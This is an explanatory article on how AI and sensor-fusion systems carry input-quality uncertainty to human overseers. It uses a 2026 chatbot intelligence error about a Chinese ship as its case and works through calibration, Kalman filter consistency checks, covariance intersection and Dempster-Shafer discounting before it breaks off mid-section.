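# How AI systems report input-quality uncertainty to the people who oversee them

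## What input quality is, and how warnings about it get lost

Many decisions that people make with the help of AI pass through a decision chain, a sequence of sensors, models and people in which each stage works on the output of the one before. For example, a sensor or a document supplies data, one model interprets them, another model plans or writes a summary, and then a person approves the result. The overseer is the person or body that can approve, correct or stop what the chain recommends. Input quality is how far the data entering a system can be relied on, given their noise, completeness, age and authenticity. When the data are poor, the system's confidence (the probability, or a score used in place of one, that it attaches to its output) should be lower, and the overseer should see the lower figure. Sometimes the confidence stays high anyway, or it falls but the overseer is not told.

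### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The finding was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

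Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's special forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

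Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's reporting, in which four people described plans to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation, and found the chatbot's error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

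All of this comes from unnamed sources. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, had no immediate comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

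On these accounts the failure was a wrong inference, and none of them points to a broken sensor or a forged manifest. Ynet, Schuler and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* mention no caveat of any kind, so they give no evidence that the chatbot hedged its answer and the formatting removed the hedge. They do support the claim that a conclusion that deserved considerable doubt reached commanders in a document with no apparent sign of that doubt. The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other", and Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them.

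A handoff is the point at which one stage passes its output to the next, and details about where a claim came from are easily lost there. The news coverage of this story has a small example. CNN credited officials with discovering the error, but the Jerusalem Post's later *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst. It also attributes the detail about the aircraft to "the two other sources", although one of CNN's sources for that detail was also a source for the detail about the boarding party. A reader of the later version would count four sources for those two details instead of CNN's three.

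### Four failures that look alike from the end of the chain

A commander with a wrong report in hand cannot tell from the report alone which stage failed. There are at least four candidates.

| What fails | What it would mean in the ship case | What the accounts establish |
|---|---|---|
| The input is bad | The manifest data or an intercepted message is wrong, incomplete, old or forged | Nothing points to this, but the real cargo is unknown |
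| The input is good and the inference is bad | The data are sound and the chatbot's conclusion does not follow from them | The closest match to what CNN's sources describe |
| The confidence does not fall | The evidence is thin and the chatbot's answer is as firm as if it were strong | Unknown |
| The confidence falls, and a handoff drops it | The chatbot's answer has a hedge, and the analyst or the formatting step leaves it out | Unknown, though the standard format would have made it easy |

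These problems need different repairs. Better sensors or authenticity checks would help with a bad input but not with a bad inference. Engineers might retrain a model so that its confidence falls when it should, but the retraining won't help if the next stage has no field for the confidence score. Much of the public worry has been about the input. According to The Jerusalem Post, CNN mentions analysts' long-standing fear of a "catastrophic miscalculation" by countries that rely on poor or corrupted data. The ship report seems to show that sound data may not be enough.

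One wrong answer is also weak evidence that a system is overconfident. If a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and one is wrong, its confidence matches its accuracy. So nobody could judge from the ship case alone whether the chatbot's confidence was too high, even with the original chat log.

Merging sources also makes input quality harder to judge. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot "fused together" open-source and secret material, which can differ greatly in reliability. Once a model has blended the two into one sentence about cargo, the reader can no longer tell which kind supports the claim, and the reliability grades that intelligence services give their sources can't be matched to it.

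A clearer example of a lost warning also comes from press reports. In late February 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which found two central failures: people missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and the military's systems did not exchange data with one another. The warning came from a person, but a model's score can go missing between two unconnected systems in the same way.

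### Kinds of poor input

Noise is error that varies from one reading to the next, and every sensor has some. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a draft textbook from the University of Groningen, gives the example of lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light. Lidar's error is usually proportional to the distance, so its readings are noisier for far objects than for near ones. Documents have noise too, such as a bad scan or a garbled transcription. A steady error, like that of a clock set two minutes fast, is worse in one respect, because repeated readings agree with each other and averaging them does not remove the error.

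Missing data are readings or pages that never arrived. A gap does limited harm if later stages can detect it. It does more harm when software fills it with a default value or an estimate, because the record then looks complete and the next stage can't tell measured entries from filled ones. A language model can create much the same problem by writing a fluent sentence in a summary where the source had nothing.

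Data can also be accurate when recorded but out of date when used. A receiver might fix a ship's position to within ten metres. An hour later, at 15 knots, the ship could be 15 nautical miles away, but the screen would still show the old position just as precisely.

Falsification is deliberate error, such as when a crew broadcasts a false position or carries false papers. Noise is unintentional, but a forger can choose the error that does the most damage and make the forged input look cleaner than real input.

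Only some of these problems can be detected from the content alone. Noise shows up as scatter, and a gap is visible unless someone has filled it. But an old photograph can be as sharp as a new one, and a competent forgery looks genuine. To catch outdated or forged input, a system needs a timestamp attached to the data, a digital signature, or an independent source for comparison. If the model receives only the content, its confidence may be as high as it would be for current, genuine input.

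### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, comes from the data, for example from sensor noise, randomness in the process being measured, or disagreement among human annotators about a label. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from what the model has failed to learn, because the training set was small or had gaps, or because the model has the wrong form. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

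Valdenegro-Toro uses everyday examples. When someone measures a table several times with a ruler, the readings vary slightly, however many times they repeat the measurement. A classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat fails on many cats until its makers add more pictures of cats.

In symbols, the measured value is

f(x) = g(x) + ε

where g is the true function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². If σ² is the same for every input, the noise is homoscedastic. If it changes with the input, as it does for lidar, the noise is heteroscedastic, and a model has to estimate a separate σ² for each input. (Sensor fusion, the practice of combining measurements into one estimate, keeps similar figures in a matrix called the covariance.) Valdenegro-Toro treats the total uncertainty of a prediction as the simple sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

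Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate when inputs are degraded. In a blurred photograph of a ship, for example, the blur has destroyed detail, so even a perfect model could not read the name on the hull. That part of the uncertainty is aleatoric. But if the training photographs were all sharp, the model has not learned from any like this one, so part of the uncertainty is epistemic. Both parts should be higher than for a sharp photograph. However, the model learned to estimate noise from sharp photographs, so its σ² for the blurred one is an extrapolation. This epistemic problem may make the aleatoric estimate too low.

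An overseer probably most needs to know what would help. Retraining on blurred photographs may resolve the epistemic uncertainty, but it cannot recover the name on the hull, which requires another photograph. Textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, meaning that more training will not reduce it, though a second look from closer range often will. Repeating the same poor measurement helps less because, as Valdenegro-Toro points out, averaging the results depends on assumptions about how the errors behave. Some bad inputs raise neither kind of uncertainty. A forged manifest, for example, can be legible and closely resemble the manifests in the training set.

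### Calibration, ranking and dataset shift

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For example, an image classifier might be calibrated on clean images, with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy. On blurred images, its confidence might drop to 85% while its accuracy drops to 60%, leaving it overconfident by 25 percentage points.

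The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total number. If half the images are blurred, this classifier's ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If one in ten is blurred, the ECE is 0.025, which looks excellent even though the confidence on blurred images is just as misleading.

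The grouping can hide even more, because the evaluator chooses the number of groups by hand, and scores of 0.85 and 0.90 may well land in the same one. Suppose the classifier is slightly underconfident on clean images, right 93% of the time at 0.90, and one image in ten is blurred. The combined group then has an average confidence of 0.895 and an accuracy of 0.897, so the measured gap between them nearly vanishes. An ECE that mixes clean and degraded inputs is therefore not much use for judging how a system handles the degraded ones, and the evaluator has to compute it separately for each.

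Ranking, unlike calibration, is the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With half the images blurred, the classifier in the example gets 0.70. If its makers lower the blurred score from 0.85 to 0.60, calibration becomes perfect, but ranking stays at 0.70 because the order of the images has not changed. They could also give every image 0.75, the overall accuracy. The ECE would again be zero, but the ranking measure would drop to 0.5, and an overseer could not use the scores to pick out doubtful images.

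Which property matters depends on the job. A reviewer with time to check the most doubtful tenth of the outputs needs good ranking. A commander who must weigh the chance of error against the consequences of boarding a ship needs calibration. A system that declines to answer below some confidence level needs good ranking and a threshold that suits the data. At a threshold of 0.80, for example, this classifier would answer on every blurred image.

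Both properties belong to a model together with a set of data, and they can change when the data do. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data its makers trained or calibrated it on. Suppose the makers test the original classifier when one image in ten is blurred, and then fog blurs half of them. Accuracy drops from 87% to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. Average confidence drops only from 0.895 to 0.875, so an overseer who watches it would miss most of the loss in accuracy. The overseer can't easily measure the loss directly either, because measuring ECE and ranking requires the right answers, which in the field often come late or not at all.

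Shift and poor input overlap, but either can occur without the other. A sharp photograph of a type of ship absent from the training set is a good input but a shifted one. Blurred photographs are poor inputs, but they involve no shift if the training set had plenty of them. In a toy example, Valdenegro-Toro trained a model on points from a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions go wrong, but its uncertainty grows, as one would want under shift. Larger models do not reliably do this. When Valdenegro-Toro gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on images of handwritten digits, its uncertainty was low for some of them.

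## How sensor fusion carries measurement quality into its estimates

Engineers who track ships, aircraft and vehicles dealt with bad measurements long before neural networks became common. In sensor fusion, every estimate comes with a covariance, a matrix that records how large the errors are expected to be and how they vary together. For a single quantity, such as a ship's position along a channel, the covariance is one number, the variance, and its square root is the typical size of the error. A noisy measurement should reduce the variance less than a precise one. The standard method, the Kalman filter, does this automatically, but only if it is given the correct noise level.

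### One step of a Kalman filter

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on courses at Stanford, present the filter as a cycle of prediction and correction. It starts from an estimate x with covariance P. A motion model F carries both forward to the time of the next measurement:

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The raised minus sign marks a prediction. Q is the process noise, which stands for whatever the motion model leaves out, such as currents or an unexpected turn.

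Then a measurement z arrives. The matrix H converts the predicted state into the reading that the sensor should give. The innovation ν is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one, and the innovation covariance S is how large that difference should typically be:

ν = z − H x⁻

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

R is the covariance of the measurement noise. S therefore has one part for errors in the prediction and one for errors in the sensor. The gain K depends on how the two compare, and it sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement:

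K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K ν

P = (I − K H) P⁻

(I is the identity matrix, which is simply 1 for a single quantity.)

Suppose the filter predicts that a ship is 10 km along a channel, with a variance of 4, and a radar with R = 1 measures it at 13 km. The innovation is 3 and S is 4 + 1 = 5. The gain is 4/5 = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4 km. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, which means a typical error of about 0.9 km.

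Input quality enters through R. The measurement z does not appear in the formulas for K and P, so the filter would also report a variance of 0.8 for a reading of 130 km. A strange reading cannot make the basic filter less confident, so a person or other software has to supply an R that fits the sensor's current condition.

Missing readings are easier to handle. If F = 1 and Q = 3.2, the variance of 0.8 grows back to 4 by the time of the next reading. If that reading is missing, the filter skips the correction and the variance rises to 7.2 by the following one, then to 10.4 if that is missing too. The filter can also handle an old reading if it has a timestamp, because the engineer can add process noise for the time since it was taken. Without a timestamp, the filter gives it the same R as a fresh reading.

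### When the sensor degrades

Suppose heavy rain raises the variance of the radar's errors from 1 to 16. If R rises to match, S is 20, the gain is 0.2 and the reported variance is 3.2. The filter moves its estimate only to 10.6 km and reports a typical error of 1.8 km. It has correctly given the poor reading less weight and reported more uncertainty.

If R stays at 1, the filter still uses a gain of 0.8 and reports a variance of 0.8. The actual error variance has two parts, what remains of the prediction error and the share of the sensor error that the gain lets in:

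(1 − K)² × 4 + K² × 16 = 0.16 + 10.24 = 10.4

The typical error is therefore 3.2 km, while the filter reports 0.9 km. Using the prediction alone, without the radar, would have given a smaller typical error of 2 km (the square root of its variance, 4).

The opposite mistake costs much less, as the last row of the table shows.

| Sensor's actual variance | R in the filter | Gain | Reported variance | Actual error variance |
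|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

If R is too high, the filter gives a good sensor too little weight, but its reported variance errs on the safe side. Engineers call an estimate conservative if its covariance never understates the actual errors. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU)*, note that practitioners typically overestimate both prediction and measurement covariances on purpose, because their models are never perfect. However, *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025), which concerns a camera guiding a close approach, criticizes "static, overly conservative sensor models" and argues that any fixed R will either make the filter overconfident or throw information away.

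### Checking the reported covariance

A filter is consistent when its reported covariance matches its actual errors. The most direct test is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which divides the squared error by the reported variance. In matrix form, with e for the error, it is

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the reported covariance. If the filter is consistent, the average is n, the number of quantities in the state. In the rain example it is 10.4/0.8 = 13 instead of 1. The catch is that computing e requires the true position. Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2018), in *Weak in the NEES?*, explain that engineers usually get it from simulations, which run many random histories of a detailed model of the system and compare the filter's output with each one.

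In the field, they use the normalised innovation squared (NIS) instead:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

This needs only the readings and the filter's predictions. The average NIS should be m, the number of quantities the sensor measures. In the rain example, the innovations have an actual variance of 4 + 16 = 20, but S is still 5, so the expected NIS is 4 instead of 1. With R too high, as in the table's last row, the expected NIS is 5/20 = 0.25.

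If the errors are Gaussian and the filter is consistent, NIS and NEES follow chi-square distributions with m and n degrees of freedom, which supply the thresholds. For a single measured quantity, NIS should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. One reading is weak evidence, since even in the rain example only about a third of readings would exceed that threshold. Averages detect the problem much more reliably. Over 20 independent readings, a consistent filter's average NIS lies between 0.48 and 1.71 about 95% of the time, and the degraded radar would push it above that range in nearly 99% of cases. Chen and colleagues call a filter optimistic, or overconfident, when the average is above the upper limit, and pessimistic when it is below the lower one.

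If the rain continues, the errors also feed into later predictions. With Q = 3.2, the actual error variance settles at 10.8 and the expected NIS at 6, while the filter still reports a variance of 0.8.

A high NIS shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, simulated an object that slowed from 35 to 5 metres per second and later sped up again, while two sensors tracked it with a filter that assumed constant velocity. The average NIS of both sensors left its 95% range during the braking and acceleration, because the motion model was wrong. In another simulation, the noise of one sensor drifted from 1 to 3 metres. Its NIS rose, while the other sensor's levelled off inside the range. Comparing two sensors therefore helps a good deal in distinguishing a wrong motion model from a degraded sensor.

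NIS can also miss a serious fault. Suppose the radar develops a constant offset of 5 km. This shifts the first innovation by 5 km, but the correction then moves the estimate 80% of the way to the false position. The next innovation is therefore shifted by only 1 km, and the one after by 0.2 km. Within a few readings NIS looks normal, though the estimate is 5 km off. A forger who shifts a position slowly enough could avoid even the first jump. NEES would stay high, but computing it on a real ship requires an independent position fix.

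### Estimating R while the filter runs

Since the innovations contain information about the noise, a filter can use them to update R. The simplest approach, covariance matching, compares the observed size of the innovations with the predicted size:

R̂ = average of ν² − P⁻

In the first moments of the rain, this gives 20 − 4 = 16, the right answer. The average has to run over a window of recent readings, and both short and long windows have drawbacks. With 20 independent readings, the standard error of the estimate is about 6, so R could easily come out at 10 or 22. With 200, the standard error falls to about 2, but the filter would report too little uncertainty for most of that window.

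*A geometric perspective of state estimation using Kalman filters* (2025) lists covariance matching as one of four common approaches, along with Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and correlation methods. It also states that engineers can often determine measurement noise reliably in advance, but that process noise is harder to determine. That is fair for a sensor in a stable setting, but in rain and fog the measurement noise figure set in advance goes out of date.

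Covariance matching can mistake one kind of noise for the other. If the ship turns sharply, the innovations grow and covariance matching raises R, so the filter gives less weight to a good radar just when the radar's measurements matter most. Correlation methods can help because they use each innovation's relation to later ones as well as its size. *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (2026) takes this approach, estimating Q and R together with a regression that resists outliers.

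Recent applications add safeguards. *Physics-Informed Sequential Reconstruction of Scanning Probe Microscopy Images with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) applies a Kalman filter to images that a microscope scans line by line with a fine tip. It updates R, the filter's estimate of measurement noise, only from high-quality lines, so that a brief tip crash does not distort the estimate of normal noise. It also never lets R fall below a tenth of its starting value. R hardly changed on the real data, so the paper treats the adaptation as a monitoring safeguard and claims no performance gain from it.

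*Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) updates the measurement noise covariance R from residuals, after normalising them by NIS (normalised innovation squared), and proves that the update is unbiased if the filter is consistent. This gives assurance that adaptation will not move a consistent filter away from the right setting, but the theorem does not cover inconsistent filters, which adaptation is meant to repair.

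### How discarding outliers misleads the checks

Most trackers discard measurements that are too far from the prediction. The usual rule, a validation gate, accepts a reading only if its normalized innovation squared (NIS) is below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of good readings pass. The gate protects the estimate from gross errors, but it also removes the largest innovations from the data that NIS checks and adaptive filters rely on.

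Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, worked out how much difference this makes when every assumption of the filter holds. For a sensor that measures two quantities, and a gate that accepts a share p of good readings, the average NIS of the accepted readings is

2 × (1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) / p)

For two-dimensional measurements that pass the gate, the expected average of the normalized innovation squared is 1.488 with a 90% gate, 1.685 with a 95% gate, and 1.907 with a 99% gate. An engineer who compares 1.685 with the textbook value of 2 would wrongly conclude that the filter is too cautious.

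The effect is larger when several readings pass the gate and the tracker keeps the one nearest the prediction. The average drops to 0.911 with two candidates and to 0.189 with ten. These figures assume that all the candidates come from the same distribution, but false echoes generally would not, so the size of the effect in a real tracker is less certain than its direction.

Next, Or ran 1,200 simulated tracks of 120 steps each. An adaptive filter that compared accepted readings with the usual reference value ended with R at 0.797 of its true value. A lower R makes S smaller and tightens the gate, so the filter rejects more good readings. That filter used 91.0% of its readings, compared with 93.9% for a filter whose reference value allowed for the gate. The corrected filter ended with R at 1.042 of its true value. Its average NEES was 4.40, compared with 4.96 for the uncorrected filter and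 an ideal of 4, so correcting NIS did not make the filter fully consistent. Its position error was also lower, at 4.14 compared with 4.89, but the 95% intervals overlap.

Or simulated only healthy sensors, but gating is more worrying with a degraded one because it can hide the fault. In the rain example, with R stuck at 1 and a 95% gate, the filter rejects 33% of the readings instead of the usual 5%. The remaining readings have an average NIS of 1.12, close to the textbook value of 1, because the gate has discarded most of the evidence that the radar has failed. Or's correction divides this average by the average for a healthy gated filter, here 0.76, and gives 1.48, which does look suspicious. The rejection rate is an even clearer sign, and any tracker can log it.

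### A filter that reports how much evidence it has

An average NIS of 1.5 is much stronger evidence after 500 readings than after five. The chi-square limits account for the number of readings, but the average doesn't include it, so a later stage that receives only the average can't distinguish the two cases. The self-assessing filter that Griebel and colleagues built at Ulm University outputs a second number for the amount of evidence.

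It uses subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that keeps lack of evidence separate from belief. An opinion about a set of possible outcomes consists of a belief mass b for each outcome, an uncertainty mass u, and a base rate a for each outcome, the probability it would have with no evidence at all. The belief masses and u add up to 1. To turn an opinion into ordinary probabilities, one shares out the uncertainty by base rate:

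P(x) = b(x) + a(x) u

The method runs alongside an ordinary Kalman filter and goes through these steps for each reading:

- It divides the innovation by its expected size, so that the result should follow a standard bell curve, and records which of several bins the result falls into.
- It adds that observation to a short-term opinion covering the last 35 readings.
- It compares the short-term opinion with a long-term one. If they conflict by more than a threshold, it discards the long-term opinion, since the sensor's behaviour has evidently changed. Otherwise it merges the two.
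- It multiplies the belief masses of the long-term opinion by 0.99 and moves the remainder to uncertainty, because old evidence may no longer apply.
- It compares the combined opinion with the ideal bell curve. The result is the self-assessment score.

Both comparisons use the degree of conflict, which is the distance between the two sets of probabilities multiplied by (1 − u) for each opinion. It is high only when there is strong evidence of a mismatch. The ideal curve has u = 0, so if the filter's opinion is at a distance of 0.4 from it, the degree of conflict is 0.36 when the filter's u is 0.1 but only 0.04 when it is 0.9.

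A low score is therefore ambiguous. Before the first reading, u is 1 and the score is 0, which is also the score a perfectly consistent filter would get after thousands of readings. If a handoff includes the score but omits u, a filter with no evidence will look perfectly consistent.

In the simulations, the score largely agreed with time-averaged NIS. When the noise jumped, the score changed more sharply than NIS and was steadier afterwards, and u rose as the method discarded its history. The score did not respond immediately, and with the slowly drifting sensor it took about 40 readings to separate the two sensors clearly. The comparison relies on plots of a few simulated runs and gives no detection or false alarm rates, so it shows that the method can work but not that it beats NIS by any particular margin.

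*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to tracking with missed detections and false echoes. The extended method gives separate scores for the measurement noise, the detection probability and the rate of false echoes, so an engineer can see which assumption has failed. It derives the conflict threshold from a chosen confidence level, whereas users of the earlier version had to pick the threshold by hand. The evaluation was again a simulation, modelled on bad weather.

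### Counting the same evidence twice

Even with a perfect R for every sensor, a system can become overconfident when it combines estimates. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates of the same quantity each have a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, their precisions (the inverses of the variances) add, and the combined variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. But if the second estimate is a copy of the first, it adds no information. The system still reports 0.5, or 0.1 if it combines ten identical estimates, although the actual variance is 1.

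A network can easily count the same estimate twice. One station sends its estimate to a second, which merges it with its own and passes the result to a third, which may send it back to the first. The Jerusalem Post's account of the Chinese ship could have led to the same kind of double counting.

Errors can also be related without copying. Bochardt and Uhlmann point out that temperature and vibration cause errors that persist from one reading to the next, and that two radars may use the same approximate formula to convert their readings to map coordinates. They regard independence as the only problematic assumption in the Kalman filter, because it usually can't be guaranteed. If two estimates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.9, but the formula for independent estimates gives 0.5. The version for correlated estimates needs the exact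 correlation, and overstating the correlation isn't a safe substitute, as overstating a variance is.

Covariance intersection avoids the need to know the correlation. For estimates x_A and x_B with covariances A and B, it picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computes

P⁻¹ = ω A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) B⁻¹

x = P [ω A⁻¹ x_A + (1 − ω) B⁻¹ x_B]

The weight is usually chosen to minimize the trace or determinant of P. For the two copies, this gives P⁻¹ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the reported variance correctly stays at 1.

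The reason this is safe is easy to see for a single quantity. The error of the combined estimate is P times a weighted average of e_A/A and e_B/B, where e_A and e_B are the two errors. The square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares, so the expected squared error is at most

P² × (ω/A + (1 − ω)/B) = P

This bound does not contain the correlation. Equivalently, the method inflates the covariances to A/ω and B/(1 − ω), then combines the estimates as if they were independent. The bound assumes that A and B are conservative. If a radar in the rain still reports a variance of 1, covariance intersection will carry that error into the combined estimate.

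The usual objection to covariance intersection is that it is too cautious. *State Estimation* (2026) calls its estimates pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. For a single quantity, the best weight selects the estimate with the smaller variance, so combining two sensors never improves on the better one. With more quantities, there is some gain. Suppose one radar has variances of 1 east–west and 4 north–south, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction, which is better overall than either radar alone. If the radars' errors were known to be independent, the combined variance would be 0.8 in each direction.

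Engineers can avoid some of this caution if they know something about how the errors are correlated. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, cite a proof that no conservative linear method can do better than plain covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. They also say that assuming complete ignorance is often unrealistic, because part of each sensor's error is usually known to be independent of the others. Split covariance intersection treats that part as independent. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, half from independent noise and half from error that may be shared, the split method gives a variance of 0.75, which is exactly the error variance in the worst case. The plain method gives 1, and assuming full independence gives 0.5. Cros and colleagues extended the split method to errors with a known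 correlation, such as those caused by a gust of wind that throws off every tracker of the same aircraft, and proved that the extended method is optimal for two estimates.

Partial knowledge does not always help as much. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) studied a related method and called some of their results "disappointing". Partial knowledge improved on no knowledge only in suboptimal cases or when they considered whole families of bounds.

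Neither the Kalman formula nor covariance intersection increases the uncertainty when the estimates disagree. Suppose one station puts a ship at (0, 0) and another at (4, 4), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The squared distance between them, normalised by their combined covariance, is 16, far above the 95% chi-square threshold of 5.99, so at least one station is probably wrong. Bochardt and Uhlmann describe covariance union for such cases. It places the ship at (2, 2) and increases the variance to 5 in each direction, which is large enough to allow for either station being right. An overseer would then see that the position is doubtful. Somebody still has to choose the threshold for a contradiction, and Bochardt and Uhlmann stress that no general rule can separate a fault from a rare event.

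### Discounting an unreliable source

Covariances work well for positions and speeds but less well for questions such as what a ship is carrying, where the evidence may come from an informant or a document. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, handles such evidence by distributing a total mass of 1 over sets of possible answers. Mass on a single answer supports that answer, while mass on the full set, Θ, is uncommitted. The belief in an answer is the mass that supports it, and its plausibility is the mass that does not contradict it.

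Shafer's discounting rule reduces the mass from a source of reliability α:

m′(A) = α m(A) for every set A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = α m(Θ) + (1 − α)

Suppose a source assigns 0.9 to "weapons parts" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, and its reliability is 0.6. After discounting, the belief in weapons parts is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the uncommitted amount is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46. The plausibility is still 1 because there is no evidence against weapons parts.

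The 0.54 is not a 54% probability. For decisions that need a probability, *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) describes a common rule that splits the uncommitted mass equally between the possible answers. With two answers, "weapons parts" gets 0.54 + 0.23 = 0.77. An overseer who saw only 0.77 could not tell whether it came from plentiful mixed evidence or from one doubtful source.

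Discounting matters most when sources conflict. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) warns that the results may be counterintuitive when conflict is high. In a version of Lotfi Zadeh's classic objection, one source assigns 0.99 to machine parts and 0.01 to weapons parts, and another assigns 0.99 to grain and 0.01 to weapons parts. Weapons parts is the only answer to which both sources assign any mass, so the rule gives it a belief of 1. With both sources discounted at 0.6, the belief in weapons parts falls below 0.01, machine parts and grain get 0.37 each, and 0.25 stays uncommitted.

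Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, so the same evidence can again be counted twice. Two independent sources that each give a discounted belief of 0.54 combine to 0.79. If one source reaches the analyst by two routes, the rule still gives 0.79, which is unjustified because the second report adds no new evidence.

The reliability figure, like R, has to come from outside the message, and is often a judgement. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010) assigned reliabilities of 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 to four sources in a worked example about a suspected car bomb, and acknowledged that the values were approximate. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) uses a small network to learn each source's reliability from its evidence and from how far that evidence departs from the average of all the sources.

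A single reliability figure for a source may also be too crude. A cargo manifest, for example, may be very reliable if the cargo is legal and close to worthless if it is contraband. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), which combines different kinds of medical scan, uses a separate reliability figure for each possible true answer.

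## How neural networks' confidence responds to degraded inputs

A standard neural network has no separate term for input quality, unlike a Kalman filter, which has the noise covariance R, though engineers sometimes set it incorrectly. The network computes its confidence from the same data as its answer, so a degraded input lowers the confidence only if the resulting changes in the network's internal values happen to reduce it.

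### Where a classifier's confidence comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual measure of a network's confidence is its largest softmax probability. Suppose a network sorts photographs of ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats, and one photograph gives logits of 4, 1 and 0, in that order. The softmax probability of a cargo ship is then 0.94.

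The confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 also give 0.94, so the confidence does not show whether the evidence was strong or weak overall. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed answers, so the network has to divide all the probability among cargo ship, tanker and fishing boat even when the photograph shows only fog.

Valdenegro-Toro points out that the usual training labels give the right answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0, which pushes the network towards extreme confidence. The labels don't record how good the photograph is. If the training set has many blurred photographs, the network can learn to be less confident about blur, because confident mistakes on those photographs raise its training loss. If a kind of damage was absent from training, the network has not learned to adjust its logits for it. Even without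 such training, blur often brings the logits closer together, which lowers confidence, though not necessarily by the right amount. Glare that happens to resemble part of a tanker could raise confidence.

### Networks that predict their own variance

A network that estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a ship, can have two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The variance looks like the Kalman filter's R, and for familiar kinds of noise it does much the same job. The usual training loss is

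L = Σ [log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²]

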